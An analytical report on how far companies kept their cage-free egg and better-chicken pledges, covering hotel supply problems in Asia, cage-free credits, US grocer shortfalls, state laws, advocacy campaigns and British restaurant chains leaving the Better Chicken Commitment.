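The World Sustainable Hospitality Alliance, an industry body, commissioned Caputo and Sun's report to find out why hotels were making uneven progress. The two economists interviewed staff at seven hotel groups and three animal welfare groups, and used confidential purchasing data from hotels. Outsiders can't check those data, and the hotels had an interest in blaming the egg market. Still, the report is the most detailed account of what happens when hotels try to carry out a global pledge in a country with few cage-free farms.

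China produces about 40% of the world's eggs, but only about a tenth of its eggs are cage-free. Hotels told Caputo and Sun that cage-free eggs cost about 10% more than ordinary ones in Europe, 20 to 35% more in the United States, and 80 to 300% more in developing markets. Many said they could not absorb an increase of more than roughly 50%. Hotels also use a lot of liquid egg, which is often harder to find cage-free because it has to pass through a processing plant.

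Even the basic figures on cage-free eggs are unreliable. Caputo and Sun put Japan's cage-free share of production at about 8%, while Uehara-Cavalier's *Cage-Free Egg Market Prevalence In Japan And Future Strategy* (2026) puts the market share at 1.12%. For India, Caputo and Sun give 5 to 10% in one passage and about 20% in another.

Weak certification makes it harder to know whether a hotel has bought cage-free eggs. In Asia and Latin America, buyers don't trust suppliers' own claims and rely on outside certifiers. One welfare group considered a Chinese certification scheme adequate for basic compliance but below international standards. Some hotels cannot tell from their records which of their eggs are cage-free. In Africa, about 39% of eggs come from hens outside cages, but most of these come from backyard flocks that could not reliably supply a hotel chain.

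Franchising is a further obstacle. A hotel chain can set purchasing rules for the hotels it manages, but it can often only suggest suppliers to franchisees, who run hotels under its brand. In most regions, the cage-free share is 20 to 50 percentage points lower in franchised hotels than in managed ones. In Europe, the shares are about equal because cage-free eggs are easy for everyone to buy.

In India, many small producers sell eggs through informal markets, so few buyers are large enough for their pledges to change much. In some other countries, law or custom rules out public protest. In Japan, The Humane League's staff have instead met privately with companies and told them that the change is coming anyway and they would do better to prepare early.

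Caputo and Sun conclude that hotels in many countries lack supply, not commitment. The welfare groups they interviewed disagreed. They said that many chains had pledged between 2016 and 2018 but had started serious work only in the past year or two, and that local hotels often didn't know a pledge existed. Company reports collected by advocates in LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026) allow a rough comparison:

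| Company | Western markets | Asian markets | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHG | US 99.2%, Europe 79.9% | Greater China 0%, East Asia and Pacific 8.9% | Hotels that meet the pledge |
| Accor | Not given | South Korea 91%, Philippines 88%, Thailand 80% | Hotels offering only cage-free eggs |
| Marriott | US 90.8% | Greater China 59.1% | Spending on eggs at managed hotels |
| Hilton | Not given | Philippines 100%, Malaysia and Thailand over 95% | Eggs bought by managed hotels |
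| Unilever | Europe and North America 100% | Asia and Oceania 7% (2023) | Eggs used |

IHG's figures include hotels that serve no eggs, and the companies use different measures. Even so, Accor's result in South Korea suggests that supply doesn't decide everything. Hotels need few eggs compared with supermarkets, so a determined chain can find enough cage-free eggs even where more than 95% of hens are in cages, though a large grocer could not.

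The abolitionist newsletter HERBIVORE CLUB (2026), in *Hotels, Eggs, and the Corporate Capture of Animal Advocacy*, cited Caputo and Sun's findings as evidence that global pledges are "theatre", because they depend on laws and farms that hotels don't control. It would prefer donors to fund campaigns against eating any eggs. The criticism has some force where a company promised eggs that nobody nearby produced, and several multinationals, including Unilever, have since withdrawn. But supply also responds to buyers. Indonesia has gone from a few cage-free farms to about 20, and Mendez and Peacock's results also suggest this.

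### Paying for cage-free eggs that someone else eats

In October 2020 Global Food Partners, a consultancy in Singapore, launched a scheme for companies that could not find cage-free eggs in Asia. A participating company keeps buying caged eggs but also buys credits, which pay a certified cage-free farmer the extra cost of producing the same number of eggs. The farmer then sells those eggs at the ordinary price. Compass Group India bought about 4,000 credits to offset four million caged eggs, and three Indian farms received the money (Protein Report, *Compass Group India backs cage-free egg transition with credits and training center*).

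The Humane League's *What Are Cage-Free Impact Incentives, and How Do They Spare Hens* gives an example with invented prices. A company needs a million eggs but can find only 500,000 cage-free eggs, at $1.50 each. It buys another 500,000 from caged hens at $1 each, and pays 50 cents an egg for a different farm to produce 500,000 cage-free eggs. The total is $1.5 million, the same as a million cage-free eggs would have cost.

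The best argument for credits is that a hen benefits just as much from leaving a cage no matter who eats her eggs. Credits also let a remote ski resort in northern Japan pay for better hen housing without having the eggs shipped there, and they give farmers an income before local buyers are willing to pay more.

But a credit helps hens only if it changes what a farmer does, which it doesn't if the farm would have stayed cage-free anyway. The Humane League says credits differ from carbon offsets because they pay for cage-free eggs that would not otherwise exist. Sellers of offsets make the same kind of claim, though, and for credits it needs to be checked farm by farm. Hotels told Caputo and Sun they worried that credits might add cage-free eggs to the market without replacing any caged ones. Credits from European farms would not increase supply in Asia, where few farms are eligible to sell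 them. If credits cost less than buying cage-free eggs directly, a company has a reason never to switch.

Advocates also disagree about whether credits can fulfil a pledge. The Humane League says they can, and the Open Wing Alliance congratulated Lagardère Travel Retail, which runs shops and restaurants in airports, on reaching 100% with the help of credits. Compassion in World Farming's *Position Note* (2024) accepts credits only where cage-free eggs are not available at scale, and only if the company switches to real cage-free eggs within three years. Until then, the company must report credits separately and may not say it has met its commitment. Compassion in World Farming's rule is safer because it preserves the pressure to build a local supply. Welfare groups told Caputo and Sun that combining credits with cage-free eggs had worked especially well in southern India, but no official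 figures show how many credits companies have used there.

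## Did the companies keep their promises?

Many companies kept their promises, but most of the largest American grocers did not. By February 2026, companies worldwide had met 64% of the cage-free pledges due by the end of 2025, according to the Chicken Watch data that Faunalytics cites. McDonald's met its US pledge two years early. Walmart and Kroger were still far from their goals, and this matters more than a count of companies would show, because shops sell over half of the eggs in the United States.

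### How many hens have left their cages?

In May 2026 about 48% of American laying hens were cage-free, according to *Egg Industry Statistics*, a page from the Iowa Egg Council. USDA (2026) reported 148.8 million cage-free hens at the start of July, including 21.9 million organic hens. In mid-2025 the cage-free share was 62% in the European Union, up from 44% a decade earlier, and 82% in Britain, up from 50%, according to Bollard and Buckland.

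These percentages don't measure quite the same thing. According to Our World in Data's *Share of egg-laying hens in cage-free systems* (2026), EU governments report how many hens live in each kind of housing, while the British figure is estimated from the eggs that pass through packing stations. Going cage-free also helped American hens more, because most of them came from battery cages. The EU had already banned those, so most of the European hens that moved in the past decade came from enriched cages.

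Sources disagree about what share of US hens were cage-free at the start. United Egg Producers' *Facts & Stats* gives less than 5% for 2010, and Faunalytics gives 6% for 2015. Brulliard puts 90% of hens in cages in August 2016, which implies that 10% were cage-free. Bollard and Buckland give about 13% for "a decade ago".

Much of the disagreement probably comes from timing, because the share was rising quickly. In September 2015, the 23.6 million cage-free hens made up about 8% of a normal-sized flock, and a year earlier the share would have been about 6%. On these figures, 13% is too high for mid-2015 and fits late 2016 better. Counts also differ in whether they include organic hens, which organic rules require to be cage-free. The American share has more than tripled from any of these baselines.

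The increase still falls well short of what companies promised. In 2017, USDA estimated that the pledges would cover about 225 million non-organic hens. In mid-2026, 126.9 million non-organic hens were cage-free, or 56% of that number. This percentage overstates how far companies kept their promises, because some of those hens supply companies that never pledged, and others are cage-free because of state laws. In 2019, Saulius Šimčikas guessed that companies worldwide would keep their promises for 48% to 84% of the hens involved, which puts the American result near the bottom of his range.

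### Why did the early results look so much better?

For several years, companies seemed to be keeping about nine in ten of the pledges that came due. In May 2023 the Open Wing Alliance (2023) reported that companies had met 89% of the pledges due by 2022. A year later The Humane League gave the same rate for deadlines up to 2023, and by July 2025 the rate for deadlines up to 2024 was 92%. In February 2026, with the 2025 deadlines included, the rate was 64%.

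The earlier figures may have been accurate, but they covered an unusual group of companies, because each company chose its own deadline. A company that promised to finish by 2020 probably had a good idea where its eggs would come from, while many companies chose 2025 because it was far away and others had chosen it. Faunalytics notes that many companies set their deadlines in response to campaign pressure or a popular benchmark date rather than from a realistic plan.

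More than 1,000 pledges, about 40% of the total, had a 2025 deadline. If about as many pledges were due before 2025, and companies met 93% of those, a combined rate of 64% would mean they met only about 35% of the pledges due in 2025.

The alliance's own totals contained a warning. Companies had completed 1,157 of almost 2,500 pledges by May 2023, and 1,199 of nearly 2,600 a year later. That is an increase of only 42, when more than 1,300 pledges were still outstanding. The pace then picked up, and by June 2025 Bollard and Buckland counted over 1,400 companies that had finished, out of more than 2,700 that had pledged. (Open Philanthropy's higher total of 3,400 probably counts some multinationals more than once.)

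Counting companies also hides differences in size. When an advocate announced the 92% figure in the forum post *As of July 2025, 92% of cage-free egg commitments* (2025), a reader asked for the rate by number of hens or eggs, because the company count would be too optimistic if the biggest buyers were less likely to follow through. This happened in the United States, where Walmart's pledge covered 35 million hens but counts as only one failure.

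The 64% may rise a little, because some companies finish late and a company counts as having met its pledge only once it announces this publicly. The rate for deadlines up to 2023 rose from 89% to 93% after the alliance first published it, according to a comment on *89% of cage-free egg commitments with deadlines of 2023*. But some of the companies that missed 2025 have dropped their pledges, so a similar rise looks unlikely.

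Companies' own progress reports were also an unreliable guide. In early 2024, *100% of McDonald's eggs in the US now come from cage-free hens*, from HSUS (now Humane World for Animals), listed nine companies as on course to meet their 2025 goals. One of them, Aramark, reached only 77% cage-free in the United States in 2025. Campaigners targeted another, Norwegian Cruise Line, in 2026 for abandoning its pledge.

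### Who kept their pledges?

McDonald's stopped using eggs from caged hens in its American restaurants at the end of 2023. It was buying nearly 2 billion eggs a year for them, so this one pledge moved about as many hens out of cages as advocates had predicted in 2015. Bollard and Buckland also list Starbucks, Amazon and Costco among the companies that have fulfilled their pledges, but Vox's *The real reason all of your eggs still aren’t cage-free* (2026) describes Costco, along with Trader Joe's and BJ's, as having "mostly fulfilled" its pledge.

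Large food manufacturers did fairly well too. The Humane League's *DID THESE COMPANIES KEEP THEIR PROMISES?* (2026), which summarises its report on cage-free eggs in American food manufacturing, found that most of those reviewed had followed through. Danone reached 100% cage-free in 2020, Hain Celestial in 2021, Hershey in 2022 and Campbell's in 2025, according to *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (Ohlemeier, 2026). But the butter maker Land O'Lakes and the baker Flowers Foods removed their policies, stopped reporting and missed their 2025 deadlines. Some manufacturers made progress partly by changing recipes to use fewer eggs.

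Supermarkets account for most of the shortfall. Josh Balk, who now runs the Accountability Board, a group that presses companies to keep their animal welfare promises, told Vox that grocers are the main reason the country is at roughly 48% and not 80%. He negotiated many of the original pledges and is hardly neutral, but the record of individual companies supports him:

| Company | Deadline | Result |
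|---|---|---|
| McDonald's (US) | 2025 | 100% at the end of 2023 |
| Costco | None | Nearly all cage-free |
| Walmart | 2025 | Far behind; abandoned the deadline |
| Kroger | 2025 | Far behind; abandoned the deadline |
| Target | 2025 | Moderate progress; missed the deadline |
| Albertsons | 2025 | Removed its goal of reaching 100% |
| Ahold Delhaize (US) | 2025 | Moved the deadline to 2032 |
| Aramark | 2025 | 77% in the US, 83% in Europe |
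| Grupo Bimbo | 2025 | 46% in North America; no new date |
| Dunkin' (US) | 2025 | About 30% of breakfast sandwich eggs, in a 2022 report |

The figures for the last three companies come from their own documents, which advocates collected for LiveNews.co.nz. Grupo Bimbo had produced its timeline in 2015 the day before a campaign was due to start, and Dunkin' had pledged after years of friendly talks. Neither route guaranteed that the company would follow through. Setting a deadline didn't guarantee it either. Costco never set one, yet it did far better than the rivals that promised to go cage-free by 2025.

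Restaurants did better partly because they use eggs as an ingredient. When McDonald's changed its supply, customers had no cheaper version of the same sandwich to choose. A supermarket sells caged and cage-free eggs side by side, so it can increase its cage-free range for years without giving up the caged eggs. But supermarkets can stop selling caged eggs entirely, as seven of the ten largest British chains and almost all the major German ones have done.

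Outside the West, several companies have narrowed or withdrawn global promises. In September 2026, Kraft Heinz published a policy that commits it to cage-free eggs only in North America and Europe. Elsewhere, it says it will monitor availability and price. Sodexo, the first big caterer to pledge in 2015, now gives itself until 2035 in countries where supply is still developing. The hotel group Radisson said it would rather focus on carrying out its policy than set new public targets it did not know how to reach.

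### Do the companies' excuses hold up?

Companies that missed their deadlines have mostly blamed weak demand from customers, high prices or a lack of supply.

Kroger emphasised demand, saying that the cage-free share of its customers' purchases had risen only slowly. Bollard and Buckland reply that Kroger promised to stop selling eggs from caged hens, not to wait and see what shoppers would choose. They are right about Kroger, but Walmart's case is less clear because its 2016 pledge was explicitly subject to customer demand. When Walmart said that shoppers and suppliers "have not kept pace with our aspiration", it was invoking a condition that it had written into the pledge. Advocates accepted that wording at the time and celebrated the pledge as their biggest win.

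Shoppers' choices are also poor evidence of what they think about cages. Supermarkets don't label eggs as coming from caged hens, and many cartons carry reassuring phrases about local farms or vegetarian feed. In one survey cited by Faunalytics, 56% of egg buyers did not know whether their grocer had a cage-free policy. In another, 46% of a large chain's customers said they would definitely or probably shop elsewhere if it broke a cage-free promise. Few seem to have done so, as one would expect if most never noticed.

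#### Prices on the shelf

Target said that cage-free eggs cost much more than ordinary eggs, which it called its most affordable protein for families. This was true at a Target in Chicago in June 2025, where the cheapest dozen cage-free eggs cost $4.69 and the cheapest dozen caged eggs $2.99. But in nearby Michigan, which bans the sale of caged eggs, Target was selling a dozen cage-free eggs for $2.99.

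Bollard and Buckland found the same pattern at every other chain they checked. Where stores could sell both kinds, cage-free eggs cost from $1 more than caged eggs at Kroger to $2.50 more at Publix. Where the law allowed only cage-free eggs, they cost about as much as caged eggs did elsewhere. Producers spent only 19 cents more per dozen on cage-free eggs, so higher production costs can't explain most of the price difference.

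A likely explanation is that supermarkets use cage-free eggs to charge more to shoppers who are willing to pay it. In the study in which 55% of shoppers would pay nothing extra for cage-free eggs, another 26% would pay $2.51 more a dozen and 19% would pay $3.74 more. A shop that sells both caged and cage-free eggs can sell cheap eggs to the first group and expensive ones to the other two. If it can sell only cage-free eggs, it has to price some of them low enough for everyone, and can charge the other two groups extra only for organic or pasture-raised eggs.

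This also means that keeping the pledge costs a grocer more than 19 cents a dozen. Suppose a chain sells 100 dozen eggs, 30 of them cage-free at a premium of $1. If it goes fully cage-free and charges its old price for caged eggs, it loses the $30 premium and pays an extra $13.30 for the 70 dozen that used to be caged. Together these cost it about 43 cents per dozen sold. The example assumes that wholesale prices differ only by the cost of production and ignores what the chain could earn on organic eggs, but it shows why a grocer might resist the change even though it adds little to the cost of producing eggs.

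The price comparison is only one author's check of a few chains in a single month, when bird flu had made caged eggs unusually expensive. The chains may also have accepted lower profits on eggs in Michigan to stay competitive and made up the money elsewhere. Still, Nancy Barr, the head of Michigan's poultry trade body, has said egg costs there stayed low after the state went fully cage-free, and credits more than a decade of preparation. She represents the farmers who had to pay for the new barns, so she had little reason to play down the cost.

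#### Supply and bird flu

The food distributor US Foods blamed bird flu and other market forces outside its control, and Chick-fil-A gave a similar explanation. According to Bollard and Buckland, neither company had made much progress before the outbreak. In early 2025 the disease killed a larger share of caged hens (12.3%) than of non-organic cage-free hens (7.8%), according to Farm Action's *How USDA’s Egg Prices Data Exposes the Pitfalls of Corporatized Production* (2025). Vox notes that cage-free farms suffered more in some other periods, so bird flu explains temporary shortages better than it explains ten years of slow progress.

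The country's cage-free flock had grown to 146.4 million hens by March 2026, 16% more than a year earlier, according to Agri-Pulse's *Egg prices avoid past spikes with fewer HPAI cases* (2026). Over roughly the same period, the retail price of eggs fell from $5.90 to $2.50 a dozen. Companies that had waited for the crisis to pass could then have set new dates, but most of the big grocers did not.

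If Walmart, Kroger and Albertsons had all tried to buy only cage-free eggs at the end of 2025, there would not have been enough, because there were too few cage-free barns. So advocates go too far when they suggest that there were always enough eggs. They cite a January 2025 survey in which 49% of large egg producers expected no shortage in the next two years and nearly all the rest expected only brief ones, but those producers were presumably thinking of the orders they expected to receive.

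But the grocers were partly responsible for that. Their pledges had given farmers about nine years' notice, and a chain that placed no firm orders during those years can't fairly blame farmers for building too little. Money was not the main obstacle for producers either, since high egg prices had brought them record profits. Those profits prompted a price-fixing investigation, which Cal-Maine and other producers settled in June 2026 (The Poultry Site, *Egg producers settle US price-fixing probe for $3.3M*, 2026).

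Bird flu and high prices were real problems in 2025, but they don't explain why Costco managed the change and Kroger did not. The simplest explanation is that selling both caged and cage-free eggs was profitable, and breaking the promise had so far done companies very little harm.

### How much did state laws do?

While companies worked on their pledges, advocates were winning laws. Massachusetts voters approved one in 2016. Truthout's *Corporate cage-free commitments are only meaningful with accountability* reports that Californians voted in 2018 to ban the production and sale of eggs from caged hens by 2022, closing the gap that Proposition 2 had left. Both measures won more than 60% of the vote. The Humane League now counts ten states that have banned producing eggs from caged hens, selling them, or both.

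The effects of laws and pledges are hard to separate because both pushed the same companies at the same time. Caputo, Lusk and Tonsor (2023), in a study funded by egg producers and the grocery industry, credit the growth of cage-free farming to state laws, retailers' pledges and consumer demand. That is surely right, but it leaves open how much each contributed.

In mid-2025, bans on selling caged eggs were in force in seven states, which have a little under a quarter of the country's population. If people there eat an average number of eggs, the laws account for up to about 23 of the 48 percentage points. Another 6 or so may reflect shoppers in other states who would have bought cage-free eggs anyway, assuming their share stayed at its 2015 level. That leaves roughly 19 points for pledges and any growth in demand. The true figure could easily be several points higher or lower, partly because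 some companies in the seven states would have gone cage-free without a law.

This calculation makes the companies that fell behind look worse. Bollard and Buckland estimate that Walmart, Kroger, Target, Albertsons, Subway, Marriott and Best Western each sell or use at least 25% cage-free eggs, enough to keep over 30 million hens out of cages. They concede that state laws may be the main reason. A national chain that only obeyed those laws would reach a share not far below 25%, depending on where its shops were.

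Many of the same multinationals also made pledges in Canada, but the egg industry there moved largely to enriched cages, and only 18% of hens are cage-free. Mendez and Peacock separated the effect of pledges from that of laws, but their data end before most of the American laws took effect and before the 2025 deadlines. Pledges seem to have worked without laws at companies such as McDonald's, but there is much less evidence that they did at American supermarkets.

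#### Attempts to undo the laws

When egg prices rose in 2025, politicians moved to weaken the state cage-free laws. Nevada's Republican governor suspended the state's ban for 120 days, and Arizona's Democratic governor delayed her state's by seven years. The US secretary of agriculture, Brooke Rollins, pressed Congress to override every state ban on the sale of caged eggs. The Humane League correctly points out that no state has ever repealed a cage-free law, but Arizona's delay still postpones most of the law's benefit to hens.

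A federal override would do more damage than any one company's broken pledge, because it would let the grocers that have relied on state laws go back to selling caged eggs everywhere. New state laws are unlikely to make up for the loss. According to Vox, nearly all the states that passed cage-free laws have put them into effect, and few others seem likely to pass them.

Farmers' investments should make the progress harder to reverse. At a trade show in 2024, makers of hen housing told Bollard that almost all of them had stopped selling new cages in North America and Europe. In 2021, egg producers stopped reporting plans to build or expand caged farms, according to The Humane League (2026). Old cages could stay in use for decades, but farmers who have built new aviaries also have good reason to keep using them.

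#### The delayed European law

The European Commission promised that by 2023 it would propose a ban on cages, but it missed that deadline. It opened a call for evidence in June 2025, and its proposal on laying hens and broilers is now due by the end of 2026. In November 2026 advocates launched a campaign urging the Commission not to delay again, according to Humane World for Animals' *EU delays on cage rules prolong hens’ suffering*.

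The proposal will probably cover imports too. It will need to, because a ban that applied only to European farms would still allow the sale of eggs from caged hens elsewhere, as Proposition 2 did in California. The value of the EU's egg imports rose from about €40 million in 2021 to €336 million in 2025, and around nine in ten of those eggs came from caged hens, according to Animal Policy International's *EU Egg Imports* (2026).

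### Can campaigners make companies follow through?

The first large accountability campaign of this period targeted Ahold Delhaize, the Dutch owner of Food Lion, Stop & Shop, Giant and Hannaford. In December 2024 the company postponed its American cage-free deadline from 2025 to 2032, blaming bird flu, prices and weak demand, and did not promise regular progress updates. Over the next year, several groups protested at its headquarters near Amsterdam and bought Super Bowl advertisements in New England, where it has many shops.

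In March 2026 the two sides settled. Ahold Delhaize kept its 2032 deadline but agreed to set targets for every two years until then, report its progress annually, and put up signs pointing shoppers to cage-free eggs. The company told Vox that it had reached the agreement after "a constructive dialogue". Balk called the result the strongest policy of any conventional American grocer.

That may be true, but it mostly shows how weak the others are. After a year of campaigning by many of the country's largest animal groups, Ahold Delhaize had not shortened its seven-year delay at all. The campaigners did get two-year targets, so if the company misses the first one, they will know well before 2032. In 2016 they had accepted a single date nine years away, with nothing to stop a company from doing little until the last minute.

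#### Kroger and Harris Teeter

Advocates then concentrated on Kroger. In June 2026 The Humane League stepped up a campaign against Harris Teeter, a premium chain that Kroger owns (The Humane League, *Kroger-Owned Premium Grocer, Harris Teeter, Faces National Pressure and Public Accountability Campaign*, 2026). Harris Teeter's pledge should have freed 1.5 million hens from cages. The group is running television advertisements in Charlotte, North Carolina, near the chain's headquarters, and publishing messages from local shoppers (The Humane League, *Make Harris Teeter keep its word*). It also shows footage from an egg farm that allegedly supplies Kroger.

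Harris Teeter makes sense as a target. It has fewer shops than its parent, Kroger, most of its customers live in one region, and people who pay more for groceries are more likely to care how the hens live. Winning there would also make it awkward for Kroger to claim that its other chains can't change.

Animal Equality, an international animal protection group, has campaigned against Kroger itself since June, with a campaign page titled *Kroger sells eggs from extreme confinement* (Cervini, 2026). Its activists filmed themselves asking Kroger's chief executive, Greg Foran, why the company had abandoned its promise, and he did not answer. In August the group published the video and asked supporters to email him (Animal Equality, *Greg Foran*, 2026). In November it targeted another executive, who helps shape the company's public image (Animal Equality, *Kroger's reputation is on Keith's watch*,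 2026). By then, according to the campaigners, neither Kroger nor Harris Teeter had given them a real response.

Kroger pledged in 2016 after a single day of campaigning. Tyler Johnston's comparison of what a company loses by agreeing and by refusing suggests why Kroger now resists so much harder. In 2016 it could agree by publishing a statement and postpone nearly all of the expense for years, but now it would have to buy the eggs. Refusing has also become less embarrassing, because Walmart, Target and Albertsons missed their deadlines too. Walmart backed away from its pledge first and Kroger soon followed, so the cascade may have partly run in reverse, with each broken promise making it easier for other companies to break theirs.

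#### The companies that walked away

The Humane League has also tried to make it clear again which companies kept their word and which did not. Its review of food manufacturers sorts them into a "Hall of Fame" and a "Hall of Shame". Its yearly "Fair and Fowl" ranking does something similar for multinationals, and in September 2026 the group used it to launch a campaign against six of them. The Humane League's *TELL CORPORATE EXECS* names Unilever, the discount supermarket group Aldi Süd, Norwegian Cruise Line, Wyndham Hotels, the airline caterer LSG and the café chain Le Pain Quotidien. It says some have removed deadlines from their websites and others have stopped disclosing their progress. The group wants all six to reinstate their pledges and publish a clear timeline.

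Unilever's inclusion shows how quickly a company's standing can change. The Humane League's own Open Wing Alliance praised its efforts in August 2025, according to Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled*. The praise had some basis, because Unilever uses only cage-free eggs in Europe and North America, but the company has since said it will end its promise to do the same worldwide. In early November 2026, about two months into the campaign, advocates in Asia were still listing that decision among the reversals they wanted companies to undo.

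## Why has progress been slower for chickens raised for meat?

The groups that ran the egg campaigns began campaigning for broilers (chickens raised for meat) while some food companies had still not made egg pledges. In November 2016, the caterers Aramark and Compass announced broiler pledges within hours of each other. The Humane League had been campaigning against Aramark, and Compass acted after noting the pressure on its main competitor, according to Cape Gazette's *Aramark, Compass Group produce policy to address chicken abuse on factory farms* (2016). Open Philanthropy soon counted 27 more companies with similar pledges, including Burger King, Chipotle and Panera.

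More than 200 brands in the United States and Canada have since signed, according to the Better Chicken Commitment website. In Europe, over 410 companies have signed, according to Ethical Marketing News' *ChickenTrack 2025 Shows Steady Progress on Broiler Welfare*. Yet about nine in ten British broilers are still the fast-growing breeds that the pledges were meant to replace. Campaigners failed to win over some of the largest buyers, but the bigger problem has been that companies signed and then did not change the breed.

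### What does the Better Chicken Commitment require?

Five American groups published a joint standard for broilers in January 2017, and a coalition of European groups agreed on its own version the same year. The American standard took the name Better Chicken Commitment in September 2019, according to the Better Chicken Commitment site's history. In much of Europe it is called the European Chicken Commitment. The two versions differ in detail:

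| Requirement | UK and Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Space | At most 30 kg of birds per square metre | At most 6 lb per square foot (about 29 kg per square metre) |
| Breed | An approved breed, or one that passes the RSPCA's welfare test | An approved breed, or one that passes either of two welfare tests |
| Light | At least 50 lux, including natural light | At least 50 lux for 8 hours, then 6 hours of darkness |
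| Enrichment | 2 metres of perch and two things to peck at per 1,000 birds | At least one perch, platform or bale per 1,000 birds or per 1,000 square feet |
| Air and litter | EU limits on air quality | 3 inches of loose, dry litter |
| Cages | None, and no multi-tier systems | None |
| Slaughter | Gas stunning, or electrical stunning without turning live birds upside down | Gas stunning in several steps, without handling the birds first |
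| Checks | Outside audits and yearly public reports | Outside audits and yearly public reports |
| Deadline | 2026, or later for companies that signed after 2023 | 2024 for most early signatories; new ones set their own |

The British text groups these into six requirements. The first is to obey EU animal welfare law wherever the chicken comes from. Farmers in Britain may legally keep up to 38 kg of birds per square metre, and some in the EU may keep up to 42 kg.

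The breed requirement probably matters most to the birds. Breeders have increased broilers' growth rate by 400% over about 50 years, according to the Better Chicken Commitment site's summary of the science. Conventional birds now gain more than 60 grams a day and reach slaughter weight in under six weeks. Growing this fast often causes leg and heart problems. In recent studies, between 5% and 25% of broilers walked badly enough that they were probably in pain. In one experiment, slower growth improved more aspects of welfare than cutting the stocking density from 37 to 29 kg per square metre did, and the improvements were larger.

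The European Food Safety Authority's 2023 advice supports all the on-farm requirements, including slower-growing breeds, as Compassion in World Farming's *Mitigating economic and environmental impacts is critical to delivering better welfare* (2024) points out.

### McDonald's writes its own standard

McDonald's had been the most influential company to pledge on eggs, but it refused to sign the broiler standard. In October 2017 it announced eight commitments of its own, to be met by 2024 in its main markets. Poultry News listed them:

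- set targets for welfare on farms, and measure and report the results
- develop technology that monitors birds automatically
- give birds perches, things to peck at, litter, brighter light and hours of darkness
- run trials of lighting, space and genetics
- switch to gas stunning in the United States and Canada
- have outside auditors check farms
- study whether to extend the policy to other countries
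- set up an advisory council

Only the third and fifth items directly required a change in how chickens live or die. McDonald's promised to study breed and space but not to change either. Compassion in World Farming's *McDonald’s announces new global welfare standards for broilers* (2017) noted that over 50 American companies, including Subway and Burger King, had gone further than McDonald's. The ASPCA's *We’re Not Lovin’ It* (2017) called the policy "a surprising disappointment" after McDonald's pledge on eggs.

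McDonald's *Animal Health & Welfare* reports that the company met all eight of these promises by the end of 2024 in 13 markets. But outsiders can't easily judge how much the birds benefited, because the company long refused to disclose the 15 welfare indicators it was measuring. A shareholder proposal to disclose them won nearly 40% of the vote, according to PRI's *Advisory vote on the welfare of poultry disclosures at MCDONALD'S CORPORATION*.

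Some advocates think their movement should have worked with McDonald's anyway. *Animal advocates are too reluctant to sit at the industry’s*, a memo for a 2025 strategy meeting, argues that the eight commitments, if kept, could do more for broilers than the standard McDonald's rejected. Hodgson replied that this can't be right because McDonald's left out breed. Hodgson would clearly be correct if every signatory had kept its pledge. But most haven't changed breed either, so the difference between McDonald's and its competitors is smaller in practice than in their pledges.

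Nobody has published an account of why McDonald's decided differently this time. One likely reason is that far fewer customers know about breeds than about cages, so changing the breed would have earned the company less credit. Chicken also mattered more to its business than eggs did, and by 2017 chicken was outselling beef in its British restaurants.

### What has changed on British farms?

Britain has the best evidence on what happened after companies signed. The charity The Humane League UK, which campaigns there, published a frank review of its own work in April 2026. Archer-Zeff and Chappell-Bates (2026), in *THL UK’s reflections on the Sustainable Chicken Forum*, compared British chicken farming before and after the campaign:

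| | 2017 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower-growing breeds | 4–5% of birds | About 10% |
| Space | 38 kg per square metre for about 95% of production | 30 kg per square metre for about 80% |
| Natural light and enrichment | Very few birds | About 95% of birds |
| Broilers killed each year | About 1 billion | Over 1.2 billion |

The improvements in space and light are large. Most of the major supermarkets have moved to the lower density, which affects roughly 900 million chickens a year. Some of these retailers had never signed a pledge, so campaigners can't count all of this as pledges kept. Those retailers may still have been responding to the campaign, or to competitors that were.

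Britain has barely shifted to slower-growing breeds. Campaigners put their share at 10%, but the trade body UKHospitality puts it at only 5%. Even if 10% is right, growth in chicken sales has more than cancelled out the gain. On the review's figures, Britain killed about 950 million fast-growing chickens in 2017 and about 1.08 billion a year by 2026. Most of the later birds had more room and some daylight, but they still had the bodies that cause the worst problems.

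### Eight companies leave together

Eight restaurant companies announced on February 19, 2026, that they were leaving the commitment, the same year their pledges fell due. They own or run 18 brands in Britain, including KFC, Nando's, Burger King, Popeyes, Wingstop, Pizza Hut and wagamama. They formed the Sustainable Chicken Forum in its place, which UKHospitality launched. KFC had already dropped its pledge on breed in 2024, according to eFeedLink's *Major restaurant chains in UK end commitment to better chicken sourcing standards* (2026).

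The companies gave their reasons in UKHospitality's *Hospitality industry launches sustainable chicken forum to drive welfare and sustainability progress*. They objected to the breed requirement, saying that slower-growing chickens need 34.5% more water and produce 24.4% more greenhouse gas emissions, which the companies had targets to reduce. They said a full switch could cut European production by as much as 44%, at a time when demand for chicken was at a record high and bird flu had killed millions of birds. Local councils also often refused permission for the bigger farms that lower densities require.

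Members of the forum promise to keep improving welfare, support research and keep using their existing reports, but they set no figures or dates. Nando's says in *What's our connection to the Better Chicken Commitment?* that its British chicken, excluding halal meat, had met four of the six requirements. It had come very close to meeting the space requirement but had not met the one on breed.

The RSPCA, Compassion in World Farming and The Humane League UK quickly responded with an open letter asking the companies to reinstate their pledges and use the extra time on offer, The Grocer reported. Connor Jackson of Anima International said the decision was "about money and nothing else", according to Plant Based News' *Frankenchickens*. Compassion in World Farming is still asking supporters to email Nando's and KFC, which remains committed to the standard in many other countries.

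The strongest point in The Humane League UK's *Sustaining Suffering*, a longer reply to the forum's claims, is that seven of the eight companies had announced expansion plans in the past year. The reply's estimate that the companies' decision condemns 479 million birds a year to intense suffering is much less convincing. That would be about 40% of all broilers killed in Britain, and KFC, one of the biggest buyers in the group, uses only around 40 million. Imports could explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

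Because the companies left as a group, none of them stood out the way companies that refused to pledge on eggs had. If KFC had left alone, campaigners could have kept comparing it with Nando's. But Nando's, Burger King and Popeyes left too, so customers had few competitors to choose from that had kept their pledge.

### Does the cost explain it?

The best independent estimate of the cost comes from a study by Wageningen University in the Netherlands. *Impact of the European Chicken Commitment (ECC) broiler production system* compares conventional production with the European standard in six countries, using 2024 prices. On average, costs rose by 18.5% per kilogram of live chicken at the farm, from 104.3 to 123.6 euro cents. After slaughter and processing, the increase was 19.4% per kilogram of meat.

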